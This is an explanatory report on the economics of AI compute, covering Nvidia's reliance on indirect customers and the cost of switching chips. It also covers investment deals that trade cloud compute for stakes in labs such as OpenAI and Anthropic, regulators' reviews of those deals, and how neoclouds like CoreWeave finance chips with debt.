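Nvidia estimates its sales to indirect customers from purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. It estimates that some of them each account for at least 10 percent of its revenue. It also says that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Nvidia does not name the company, but OpenAI describes itself in the same words. These indirect relationships matter more than the list of direct customers for understanding who depends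 on whom.

The distinction would also complicate any law that gave American buyers priority over foreign ones. Customers with headquarters in the United States accounted for 62 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the July quarter, and those based in Taiwan for 28 percent. But Nvidia's *Segment Information* for the fiscal year to January 2026 estimates that 76 percent of the data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers came from end customers in the United States and Europe. A rule based on the direct customer's nationality would therefore delay many chips bound for American data centres. If the rule applied to the end user instead, lawmakers would have to decide whether a foreign lab that rents from an American cloud counts as an American buyer.

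### How far dependence on Nvidia is falling

Labs have signed large deals for other companies' chips. In *The Icarus Files*, Cembalest added up the computing capacity in the major labs' announced deals, counting only projects due to start in 2026 or later. The report first came out in November 2026, and Exame (2026) gives the figures from the revised version.

| Chips | Announced capacity (gigawatts) | Share of the total |
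|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | 12.11 | 28% |
| Custom chips designed with Broadcom | 10 | 23% |
| AMD GPUs | 8 | 18% |
| Amazon Trainium | 7 | 16% |
| Google TPUs | 6 | 14% |
| Cerebras | 0.75 | 2% |

An earlier version of the report put Nvidia's share at 39 percent. NDTV Profit presented that figure as a fall from more than 80 percent in 2023–2025, but the two numbers measure different things. The 2023–2025 figure is Nvidia's 83 percent share of revenue from AI chips sold to all buyers. Cembalest's count covers only the major labs' future projects and leaves out the chips that hyperscalers buy for their own products and other customers. Nvidia's share of his count could fall while its share of chip sales stayed the same.

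Announced capacity may also never become working capacity. AMD's eight gigawatts match the six it agreed with OpenAI plus the "up to" two it agreed with Anthropic. Under the original schedules, OpenAI's first gigawatt was to start in the second half of 2026 and Anthropic's in the first half of 2027. The remaining six gigawatts will arrive later, if at all. A gigawatt is a measure of electrical power, so two sites with the same power can differ widely in how much computing they do and how much revenue they bring their chip suppliers.

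The size of the revision is another reason for caution. If the other suppliers' totals stayed the same, Nvidia would need about 20 gigawatts instead of 12 to reach 39 percent, and including or excluding a few large deals is enough to account for that difference. Huang said in August that OpenAI had committed to build 12 gigawatts by 2030, about as much as Nvidia's total for all the labs in the revised count.

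The count is good evidence that labs want several suppliers, but much weaker evidence that they need Nvidia less today, because Nvidia's data-centre sales have more than doubled in a year.

### What the alternatives offer

AMD is the closest substitute for Nvidia, because it also sells GPUs to many different customers. Its Helios racks already run work for Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. But AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, has confirmed that demand exceeds supply at AMD too, so a lab that turns to it because Nvidia cannot deliver may still have to wait.

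Google now allows sales of TPUs for use outside its own data centres, as at Lake Mariner, which makes them a real alternative for a lab that wants control over its machines. However, Google also needs TPUs for its own AI lab and its cloud customers, so an outside buyer can get only as many as Google, a competitor, decides it can spare.

Using Amazon's Trainium chips ties Anthropic to Amazon's cloud. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips, and it has a deal for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon. Anthropic therefore needs fewer Nvidia chips, but it can't take the Trainium chips with it if it leaves Amazon's cloud.

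A lab can instead commission a chip for its own workloads with Broadcom's help. This gives the lab more say over the design, and it doesn't have to compete with other customers for the finished chips. But development takes a long time, and the models the chip was designed for may be out of date by the time it is ready. The lab still needs a foundry, memory and packaging, for which Nvidia has already signed contracts.

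### The cost of moving software

Even when another chip is available, a lab has to make its software run well on it. Nvidia's main advantage here is CUDA, the software platform developers use to program its GPUs. Much of a model's code is written in general-purpose tools that support several kinds of chip. The small programs that carry out the heaviest calculations are harder to move, because engineers tune them to a particular chip's memory and processing units. On a new chip, they have to rewrite or retune these programs, check that the model still gives the same results, and find out why some operations run slowly.

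This work may be getting much faster. Cembalest cites an unnamed frontier lab which reported that adapting and deploying models on AMD GPUs used to take six to twelve months and now takes three days with the help of the lab's own AI model. If other labs can do the same, software will soon protect Nvidia much less than it has. But this is one anonymous account, and it lacks the detail needed to judge how well the adapted models ran. Deploying models on AMD GPUs this quickly also does not show that a lab could train them there as easily, because a fault in the network between the chips or a small numerical difference can ruin weeks of training.

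The performance comparisons also come mostly from inference. An index estimated by Epoch AI ranks AMD's MI455X above the other chips it compares. SemiAnalysis tested the open model Qwen 3.5 397B and found that TPUs produced more output per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 at most speeds, though the tests cover only that model and depend on particular cost assumptions. Together, these results make it likely that labs can move a good deal of inference to other chips, which would free their Nvidia chips for training.

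A lab that can move its work to another company's chips has more bargaining power with Nvidia, even if it never switches. Replacing installed chips is harder because the racks, network and cooling may also have to change, so the threat to switch works best before a lab orders hardware for a new site.

So far, competition has not visibly forced Nvidia to lower its prices. When an analyst asked Kress in November whether the company would accept lower margins to protect its market share against the hyperscalers' own chips, she avoided a direct answer. Nvidia expects its margin to fall because of higher component costs, and it plans to recover part of the loss by changing its prices. That plan suggests its customers can't easily leave, though this won't be fully tested until competitors have chips to spare.

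## Investment deals that trade compute for a stake in a lab

Cloud companies and chipmakers compete for labs' business on price and delivery dates, and also by investing in the labs. In a compute-for-equity deal, the supplier gives a lab cash or cloud credits and receives shares or convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at an agreed price. The lab then spends part of the money on the supplier's cloud or chips. In AMD's deal with OpenAI, the chipmaker instead gives the lab a stake in AMD in return for orders.

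### What the investor really pays

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on that company's cloud. If the cloud company has a gross margin of 40 percent, it spends $6 billion on serving the lab and keeps $4 billion. The stake has therefore cost it $6 billion rather than $10 billion. In general, the investor's net outlay is

I(1 − f · g)

where I is the investment, f is the lab's spending with the investor as a share of that investment, and g is the investor's gross margin on the spending.

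In the early deals, f was about one or higher. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission, lists the publicly reported sums. Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud alongside Amazon's first $4 billion investment, and at least $3 billion on Google's cloud against an investment of $2.55 billion. The margin is harder to estimate. The study also reports that some labs received discounts much larger than certain advertised ones. At a 20 percent margin, the stake in the example would cost $8 billion.

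The formula overstates the investor's discount if the lab would have bought some of the compute anyway. If the lab had already planned to spend $5 billion on the investor's cloud, $2 billion of the profit would have come in without the deal. Only the other $2 billion results from the deal, so the stake costs $8 billion. A chip shortage can also reduce the discount. If the investor could have rented the same machines to another customer at the same margin, the lab's spending adds nothing to the investor's profit and the stake costs the full $10 billion. The discount is largest when the investor has idle machines, and cloud companies have had few of those lately.

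Cloud companies have other reasons to invest. One listed a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for a partnership, according to documents the FTC staff read. According to another document, such a commitment carried little risk because the cloud company could rent the machines to others or use them itself if the lab ran out of money. At least one company wanted to keep a major lab from training its models solely on a competitor's chips.

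The investor can also make far more on the shares than on the compute. Amazon's and Google's early notes convert into Anthropic shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic offered its shares to the public in November 2026 at $70 to $78. In October, Amazon still had $6.2 billion of notes that could become 1.84 billion shares, according to *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (Hindustan Times, from Bloomberg). At $70 a share, they would be worth about $129 billion on paper, far more than a few billion dollars of cloud profit.

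The formula does not work for the largest recent deals. Amazon has invested or promised about $33 billion, and Anthropic has committed at least $110 billion to Amazon's cloud, so f is more than three. With a 40 percent margin, the formula would put Amazon's net outlay at minus $11 billion. But most of the $110 billion will have to come from Anthropic's customers and other investors rather than from Amazon's investment.

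### The main deals compared

| Investor and lab | Money | Stake | Compute commitment | Control terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, OpenAI | $13.75 billion by October 2024 | About 27% since October 2025 | A further $250 billion of cloud services, agreed in October 2025 | No right to a board seat since 2023; licence to OpenAI's technology |
| Amazon, Anthropic | About $18 billion; up to $15 billion more | 14.7% after the listing | At least $110 billion through 2036 | No votes, board seat or observer; 12% cap |
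| Google, Anthropic | About $23 billion, plus $10 billion at the listing; up to $10 billion more | 13.7% after the listing | At least $114.5 billion through 2033 | No votes; 14.99% cap |
| Nvidia, OpenAI | Up to $100 billion proposed in 2025; $30 billion agreed in 2026 | Not disclosed | At least 10 gigawatts under the 2025 proposal | Not disclosed |
| AMD, OpenAI | No cash; AMD gives warrants | OpenAI may buy up to 160 million AMD shares | 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs | Warrants depend on deployment and AMD's share price |
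| Microsoft and Nvidia, Anthropic | Up to $5 billion and up to $10 billion, announced in 2025 | Not disclosed | $30 billion with Microsoft at first, later at least $44.9 billion | Not disclosed |

Microsoft's deal with OpenAI is the oldest of these. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, more in 2021, $10 billion in January 2023 and more in October 2024, according to *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by the UK Competition and Markets Authority. It received the right to a share of OpenAI's profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft's interest became an ordinary stake of about 27 percent.

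Companies may invest less than they announce, as Nvidia's deal with OpenAI shows. In September 2025, the two companies signed a nonbinding letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI deployed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. They did not complete the deal in that form. In February 2026, Nvidia instead agreed to invest $30 billion as part of a larger OpenAI funding round.

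AMD's warrants give OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, roughly a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns that right in stages as it deploys AMD's chips and as AMD's share price reaches targets of up to $600. At that price, the full 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion. The warrants work like a rebate that AMD pays in shares instead of cash. AMD's other shareholders bear the cost because the new shares reduce their percentage of the company.

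Broadcom's deal with Anthropic is closer to a loan. Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of rent on leased equipment with notes instead of cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). It cannot draw the money for anything else, so f equals one. The notes normally carry 9 percent annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic left $1 billion of rent unpaid for five years on those terms, it would owe about $1.56 billion.

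It is hard to tell how much Amazon has invested in Anthropic, even though the contracts are public. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amazon has invested $13 billion and may invest another $20 billion, while Bloomberg's figures are $18 billion and $15 billion. Both pairs add up to $33 billion, so the difference is most likely a $5 billion instalment that only Bloomberg counts as paid.

The size of Amazon's stake in Anthropic depends on which shares are counted. In October, Bloomberg calculated it at roughly 9 percent, including shares that Anthropic might still issue to others. Anthropic's amended filing in November put it at 14.7 percent after the listing, because Amazon was converting some of its notes, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Converting all of them would give Amazon 23.8 percent, but it chose not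 to waive its 12 percent cap. The cap probably counts shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, which would explain how Amazon can hold 14.7 percent. Its stake is about 1.9 billion of some 13 billion shares, and would be 12 percent of about 16 billion.

Chip and memory suppliers now invest in labs, as well as cloud companies. Seven technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside its listing. Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO* lists them as Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners, an arm of the Taiwanese foundry. Google and Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion each. Anthropic's shareholders will therefore include companies that design its chips, manufacture them, make the memory and rent out the finished machines.

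### Exclusivity and the right of first refusal

The strongest term in any of these deals was Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's compute. Until January 2025, this right covered research, products and OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. An exclusive supplier can limit a lab's growth by adding capacity too slowly. In October 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's leaders were saying Microsoft was not supplying servers fast enough.

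In January 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI changed the rule for new capacity to a right of first refusal, which obliges OpenAI to give Microsoft a chance to supply capacity before getting it from another host. Microsoft kept its exclusivity over the API. It also granted waivers that let OpenAI build capacity elsewhere, mainly for research and training, which made the Stargate programme possible, according to the CMA. A right of first refusal is weaker than exclusivity, but the holder still learns about the lab's plans early. It can also discourage other hosts, who may spend months on an offer and then lose the business to the holder.

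Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal in the October 2025 agreement that brought the $250 billion commitment. In April 2026 the companies agreed that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud and that Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology would no longer be exclusive. No single host could easily meet OpenAI's growing need for compute, which seems to have weakened Microsoft's position.

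Some clauses limit what a lab can offer elsewhere without forbidding it to use another cloud. At least one agreement in the FTC study effectively required the lab to offer models on its partner's cloud that matched those it sold directly. The lab could not release a new model through its own API first, or attract customers by selling a much better model only there. Several agreements also restricted how far labs could share benefits of the partnership with other cloud companies.

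A licence to the lab's technology gives the investor a different kind of leverage. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation." Microsoft could in principle carry on with OpenAI's models on its own machines, so OpenAI could not threaten to take them away altogether. But the licence had exceptions, including one for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

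Revenue sharing lets an investor benefit from a lab's sales without selling its shares. Microsoft and OpenAI each had rights to part of the revenue the other earned from OpenAI's technology. Cloud companies also charge for selling a lab's models. Reuters calculated in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) that they kept about 16 cents of every dollar of Claude sales made through their marketplaces in 2025. Unlike the margin on compute, this income rises directly with the number of customers the lab attracts.

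### Votes, information and conditional money

A large stake in a lab may carry no votes. Amazon and Google own Class N stock, a non-voting class mainly for Anthropic's strategic partners. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' single special share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on ordinary shareholder matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can generally elect a majority of the directors. If Amazon sold its shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares would generally gain voting rights.

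Board rights have been a minor part of these deals. Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements allowed it to appoint a director to OpenAI's non-profit parent, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements did not include that right. Microsoft later had an observer who could attend board meetings but not vote, until it gave up the seat in 2024. Amazon has neither a director nor an observer at Anthropic.

Information rights can reveal more about a lab's everyday business than an observer's seat on its board does. At least one cloud company in the FTC study saw weekly revenue trends and customer numbers, and at least one contract required the lab to share financial and performance data. Another company described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into future infrastructure needs. A cloud company that knows how much compute a lab will need in two years can order chips and power before its competitors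 do. It can also judge how urgently the lab needs the next contract. The same information may also be useful to a rival AI business.

An investor can also influence a lab by paying in stages. Amazon's promised $15 billion comes in instalments of $5 billion that depend on compute milestones. NDTV Profit describes these as targets for Anthropic to meet. Cape Fear Advisors, citing Amazon's quarterly report in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, says instead that the funding becomes available as Amazon delivers compute. This account has the more direct source, and if it is right, a delay in Amazon's building work would delay both Anthropic's compute and its funding.

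Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, according to Rijo, but the public version of the agreement leaves out the targets. If Anthropic were close to missing a target, it would have a reason to shift chips from research to paying customers, even without a vote or request from Google. Anthropic can probably resist that pressure for now because it had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, but a lab that needed the next instalment to pay its bills could not.

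### What the American study established

The FTC can order companies to answer questions and hand over documents even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google, and its staff published their findings a year later. The staff also found that at least some of the companies recognised that a cloud company might eventually buy its partner outright. The partners in at least one deal exchanged employees, and one company called embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

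The staff named three possible harms to watch. Cloud companies might limit other developers' access to compute, labs might find it too costly to move to another cloud, and the cloud companies might gain sensitive information that others lack. The staff did not conclude that any of this had happened or assess whether the deals were legal.

The study is good evidence that such clauses exist, because it draws on internal documents as well as press releases. It is much weaker evidence about any particular deal, because the staff often wrote only that "at least one" partnership contained a term, and the published version blacks out most of the details that would identify the partnership. The documents also end in September 2024, before the largest commitments. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, partly dissented from the report in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner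 Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025).

### Why the UK authority found influence but not control

The British inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI considered the narrower legal question of whether Microsoft had gained a new level of control over OpenAI. UK merger law recognises three levels. A company with material influence can affect another company's policy, a company with de facto control can determine it in practice, and a company with legal control has a formal right to do so. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can investigate when an investor first gains material influence or moves up a level.

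In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive without telling Microsoft beforehand, even though Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and only supplier of compute. Altman returned four days later. These events prompted the inquiry because the authority thought that Microsoft might have played an important part in his return and might therefore have gained control of OpenAI's commercial policy.

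The UK's Competition and Markets Authority considered three possible sources of Microsoft's control over OpenAI: its investment and governance rights, its supply of compute, and its rights to OpenAI's technology. In March 2025 the authority concluded that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it. It gave particular weight to recent changes that had made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft for compute. The companies had announced the end of Microsoft's general exclusivity as compute supplier only weeks earlier, more than a year into the inquiry. The authority did not say what it would have decided under the old terms, but its reasoning suggests that exclusive supply of compute can count towards control even when the supplier has no board seat.

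The decision also exposed a weakness in the law, which is that an investor that enters early can keep a great deal of influence without a merger review, provided it does not move to a higher level of control. Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but the authority had not investigated then because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. By the time OpenAI had become important, the deadline for reviewing the original deal had passed, and the authority could act only if Microsoft's level of control had since risen.

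Joel Bamford, the authority's executive director, stressed that the decision was about jurisdiction and should not be taken as approval of the partnership, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove saw it as a sign that technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to weaken the regulator. Critics could point to the timing, since the authority formally launched the merger inquiry on 4 March and closed it the next day. But it had been gathering evidence since December 2023, so the length of the formal inquiry is a poor measure of how thorough the work was.

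### The dispute over circular financing

Critics call these deals circular because the same companies invest money in a lab and get it back as payment for compute. Their simplest objection is that the demand is not real. A cloud company that invests $10 billion in a lab can report $10 billion of new sales, even though it mostly funded those sales itself. Investors who see only the sales may value the cloud company too highly and finance more data centres than anyone needs.

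Amazon and Google had invested about $41 billion in Anthropic by October 2026 and promised another $35 billion. Anthropic's minimum commitments to the two companies come to $224.5 billion. Even if Anthropic spent all of the invested and promised money on those commitments, it would cover only about a third of them, so the rest would have to come from other sources.

Anthropic has also spent little of the money it raised. It had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to figures from its filing reported in the newsletter thezvi. In the first half of the year it took in $16.3 billion of revenue, enough to cover the $8.95 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure. Some of its customers are the cloud companies themselves, but nearly half of the revenue came from sales through their clouds, mostly to other businesses.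 Outsiders can't make the same comparison for OpenAI, whose contracts are largely private.

A more serious version of the charge concerns a shortfall in demand. Anthropic would buy less computing power from Amazon, Amazon's stake in Anthropic would lose value at the same time, and Amazon would have to find other uses for the data centres it built for Anthropic. The cloud company in the FTC study expected that it could resell such capacity. That works if one lab fails because its models are worse than a competitor's, but not if it fails because demand for AI is lower than everyone expected. In that case, the cloud company's other customers will also need fewer chips, and rental prices will fall just when it needs to replace its largest customer.

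The companies' accounts are also linked, even when no cash moves. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its Anthropic holdings in the first quarter of 2026, of which $12.3 billion came from a higher valuation after a funding round. Anthropic recorded the other side of such gains as a cost, and changes in the value of its convertible notes and similar instruments accounted for about $72 billion of its $80.7 billion loss in the first half. Access to more compute raises a lab's value, which in turn raises its cloud investors' reported profits. A reader who looks only at profits could mistake these gains for income from running data centres.

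The companies reply that the relationships serve real customers. Anthropic says that selling Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft lets it reach businesses faster than it could alone. This explains why it sells through them, but not why they also need to own its shares. Microsoft has said that its partnership with OpenAI promotes competition and innovation. One cloud company has claimed publicly that its investment and the lab's spending commitment were separate decisions by separate teams. That defence is hard to accept because FTC staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the two as linked.

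Anthropic is more cautious in its filing than the public defence of these deals suggests. The company warns investors that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute", Reuters reports. Its cash gives it some protection if an investor withholds funding, but cash can't replace the machines it needs to train models if the same investor withholds those too.

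## Neoclouds and the debt and guarantees behind them

A lab that doesn't want to rely on its investors for machines can rent them from a neocloud. Neoclouds usually rent their chips to a few very large customers for several years at a time. They buy most of these chips with borrowed money, which gives their lenders and guarantors some control over the machines too. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had about $46.9 billion of debt in November 2026, when its market value was about $31.6 billion, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026).

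### From cryptocurrency mining to AI

Three commodities traders founded CoreWeave in New Jersey in 2017 under the name Atlantic Crypto. The company used GPUs to mine ethereum, a cryptocurrency that at the time rewarded people for performing calculations. After cryptocurrency prices crashed in 2018, it renamed itself CoreWeave and began renting its GPUs to other businesses. In the summer of 2022 it spent about $100 million on Nvidia's H100s, shortly before demand for them surged. Nvidia invested $100 million in CoreWeave in April 2023. That August, a group led by Magnetar and Blackstone lent it $2.3 billion in the first loan to use H100s as collateral.

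Bitcoin miners' machines can do little except mine bitcoin, so what the miners brought to AI was land, large grid connections and experience of running hot, power-hungry buildings. Some, such as TeraWulf at Lake Mariner, became landlords to AI companies. IREN, another former miner, also buys chips and rents out the computing power.

Nebius is what remained of Yandex's Dutch parent company after it sold its Russian internet businesses in 2024. Nebius started with about a thousand former Yandex employees and has no background in cryptocurrency mining.

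### Why labs and hyperscalers rent from them

Neoclouds can often provide new chips sooner than a customer could install its own. In CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Michael Intrator said the company was the first cloud provider to get Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks working. The company also added almost 500 megawatts of power in three months. CoreWeave says nine of the ten leading model developers use it.

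Hyperscalers rent from neoclouds too. Microsoft alone provided about 67 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, even though it can borrow much more cheaply than CoreWeave and ultimately pays for CoreWeave's loans through the rent. The extra interest is a fairly small part of that rent. On $800 million borrowed over four years, interest at 10 percent costs about $27 million a year more than at 5 percent. If the machines rent for $400 million a year, the difference is about 7 percent of the rent, which a company that needs the machines now may be happy to pay.

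Renting also leaves the neocloud with the risk that the chips will be worth little when the contract ends. If Microsoft no longer needs them after five years, it can stop renting, and CoreWeave has to find another customer for the old chips.

CoreWeave also claims to be cheaper, citing an estimate by the research firm Signal65 that its total cost to customers is up to 47 percent below the average hyperscaler's. The estimate is weak evidence of what the largest labs would save, since FTC staff found that some labs get far bigger discounts than cloud companies advertise.

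### How a loan secured on chips works

A neocloud usually looks for a customer before it borrows. In the first quarter of 2026, 98 percent of CoreWeave's revenue came from committed contracts rather than on-demand use (CoreWeave, 2026). A typical contract lasts five years. Lenders care about the contract at least as much as the chips, because the customer's payments repay the loan.

CoreWeave then sets up a subsidiary to borrow the money and own the equipment. The subsidiary takes out a delayed draw term loan, which lets it borrow up to an agreed maximum as it buys and installs the machines. Once the machines work, the customer starts paying, and the subsidiary uses the rent to cover its running costs and repay the lenders in instalments. The aim is to clear the debt before newer chips make the old ones hard to rent.

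An $8.5 billion loan from March 2026 gives lenders considerable influence over the borrower, a CoreWeave subsidiary, even if it never misses a payment. The subsidiary can draw money until June 2027 and must repay everything by March 2032. The amount it can borrow depends on the price of the equipment and on how comfortably its expected income covers the repayments. It must hold cash reserves for about three months of repayments and operating expenses, and protect itself against changes in interest rates and power costs. The agreement also restricts its ability to take on more debt, pay dividends or sell equipment.

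The effective interest rates on CoreWeave's loans of this kind, which include fees and discounts, have fallen with each generation.

| Loan | Balance in March 2026 ($ billion) | Final repayment | Effective interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDTL 1.0 | 1.4 | March 2028 | 15% |
| DDTL 2.0 | 4.4 | August 2030 | 11% |
| DDTL 2.1 | 3.0 | March 2031 | 9% |
| DDTL 3.0 | 1.7 | August 2030 | 9% |
| DDTL 4.0 | 1.3 | March 2032 | 7% |

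A likely reason is that the customers behind the loans have become more reliable. The newest loan in the table, for $8.5 billion, relies on contracts with Meta, which is much less likely to stop paying than a young AI company. Investors who lend to CoreWeave itself, with no claim on particular chips or contracts, demand higher interest rates. In April 2026 the company had to offer 9.75 percent on $2.8 billion of unsecured notes.

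Lenders have since started to accept shorter customer contracts. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) explains that in CoreWeave's earlier delayed draw loans, the customer contracts lasted at least as long as the debt. The new loan runs for about five years, but the contracts behind it are shorter. Before it has repaid the loan, CoreWeave will have to renew them or find new customers at whatever the market price is by then.

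### A worked example

Suppose a neocloud buys $1 billion of chips. It pays $200 million itself and borrows $800 million for four years at 10 percent. If it repays the loan in equal yearly instalments, each one is

L · r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where L is the amount borrowed, r is the yearly interest rate and n is the number of years. This comes to about $252 million a year. If the neocloud earns $400 million of rent and spends $80 million on power, buildings and staff, it has $320 million left to cover the instalment. Lenders divide the second figure by the first to get the debt service coverage ratio, which here is 1.27. A ratio below one means that the machines don't earn enough to repay the loan.

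| Case | Cash before repayment ($ million a year) | Repayment ($ million a year) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 320 | 252 | 1.27 |
| Rent falls by 30% | 200 | 252 | 0.79 |
| Interest rate of 7% | 320 | 236 | 1.35 |
| Interest rate of 15% | 320 | 280 | 1.14 |
| Loan lasts five years | 320 | 211 | 1.52 |
| Five years, and rent falls by 30% | 200 | 211 | 0.95 |

The rent matters much more than the interest rate. The neocloud can make its payments even at 15 percent interest, but a 17 percent fall in rent would bring the original case down to break-even. Spreading the loan over five years helps, but the lender must then rely on older chips for the last payments.

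A long contract protects the neocloud from falling market prices as long as the customer pays. With a two-year contract and a four-year loan, the neocloud would still owe $438 million when the contract ended. If rents had fallen by 30 percent by then, it would be short $52 million a year.

The neocloud's own profit is also modest until it has repaid the loan. It keeps about $68 million a year on the $200 million it invested, a yearly return of roughly 13 percent before tax if the chips are worthless after four years. If the chips still earn a good rent in the fifth and sixth years, the investment does very well. The neocloud and its lenders are both betting on how quickly the chips lose value, but the lenders get paid first.

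### How the real companies compare

CoreWeave's revenue has grown more than sixfold in two years, but its interest expense has grown even faster. The 2024 figures come from CoreWeave (2025), and the latest come from its third-quarter results (CoreWeave, 2026).

| Third quarter | Revenue ($ million) | Operating income ($ million) | Net interest ($ million) | Net loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
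| 2024 | 584 | 117 | 104 | 360 |
| 2025 | 1,365 | 52 | 311 | 110 |
| 2026 | 3,661 | 207 | 846 | 709 |

In 2024, CoreWeave's operating income was just enough to pay the interest on its debt. Two years later, it covered only a quarter of the interest. The company expects interest to exceed $1 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026.

But operating income is calculated after subtracting the chips' loss of value, so it isn't comparable with the $320 million in the example. CoreWeave's adjusted EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and certain other costs) is a closer match, and it was about $2.26 billion in the third quarter. In March the company expected to repay $6.1 billion of debt over the rest of the year, or about $2 billion a quarter. With the third quarter's interest added, debt payments come to nearly $2.9 billion for the quarter. The coverage ratio is therefore about 0.79,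 the same as in the example after rents fall by 30 percent.

This calculation is rough because the repayment schedule was six months old and includes debt other than chip loans. Part of the interest is also a non-cash accounting charge. A company growing this fast also borrows for many machines before they earn anything, so each chip loan may be safe while the company as a whole still needs new money every quarter. CoreWeave planned to spend between $37 billion and $39 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, almost three times its expected revenue.

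CoreWeave has so far raised the money it needs. In the second quarter it raised more than $10 billion through unsecured and convertible debt and took out a $3.1 billion infrastructure-backed loan, according to The Energy Mag (2026). But by November, finance chief Nitin Agrawal had ruled out more unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at the interest rates investors were then demanding, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). Chief executive Michael Intrator expected customers' advance payments and hardware partners such as Nvidia to fund most of the company's spending in 2027.

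Critics doubt that CoreWeave can ever earn enough. An analyst quoted by Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, called it "a structurally challenged business". The short seller Jim Chanos, who profits if the share price falls, argued that CoreWeave earns a pre-tax return of only 2 to 3 percent on the capital it uses. That is far less than the interest rate it pays its lenders. CoreWeave can reply that it pays for machines up front and earns the money back over about five years, so returns will look poor while it keeps expanding.

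Recent prices support CoreWeave's side. It raised prices by about 25 percent in July and another 10 percent later in the quarter, and rents on its older Ampere and Hopper chips rose by 30 to 50 percent from the previous quarter. If old chips lost their value as quickly as some critics fear, those rents should have fallen. But they rose during a severe shortage, so they are weak evidence of what a five-year-old chip will earn once supply catches up.

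CoreWeave's building leases are a less obvious risk, because the company will still owe rent if its customers leave. It expected to earn all of its contracted revenue within seven years of March 2026, but its main leases had an average of 11 years left. It had also signed leases worth a further $40.7 billion that hadn't started yet, some of them for 16 years.

Nebius has relied less on borrowing. At the end of 2025, shareholders' money funded about 37 percent of its assets, compared with 7 percent at CoreWeave and 20 percent in the example. It also asks customers to pay in advance. But its 2025 revenue was only $530 million, and it now plans to spend $40 billion. In November 2026 it lowered its outlook and had to address investors' worries about how it would pay for its expansion.

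IREN's first very large contract resembled the example. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to pay it about $9.7 billion over five years, and IREN agreed to buy about $5.8 billion of chips and other equipment from Dell. The yearly rent is about a third of the equipment's price, less than the 40 percent in the example, but IREN will collect it for five years. Microsoft also agreed to pay 20 percent of the contract in advance, enough to cover a third of the equipment's price.

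### What Nvidia's support is worth

One way Nvidia supports neoclouds is by investing in them. It bought $2 billion of CoreWeave shares in January 2026 at $87.20 each and announced a $2 billion investment in Nebius in March. It holds 9.3 percent of Nebius. Neoclouds don't have to repay this money, and having it lets them borrow more. The investments have been risky for Nvidia, though. In mid-November CoreWeave's shares traded at about $58, a third less than Nvidia had paid.

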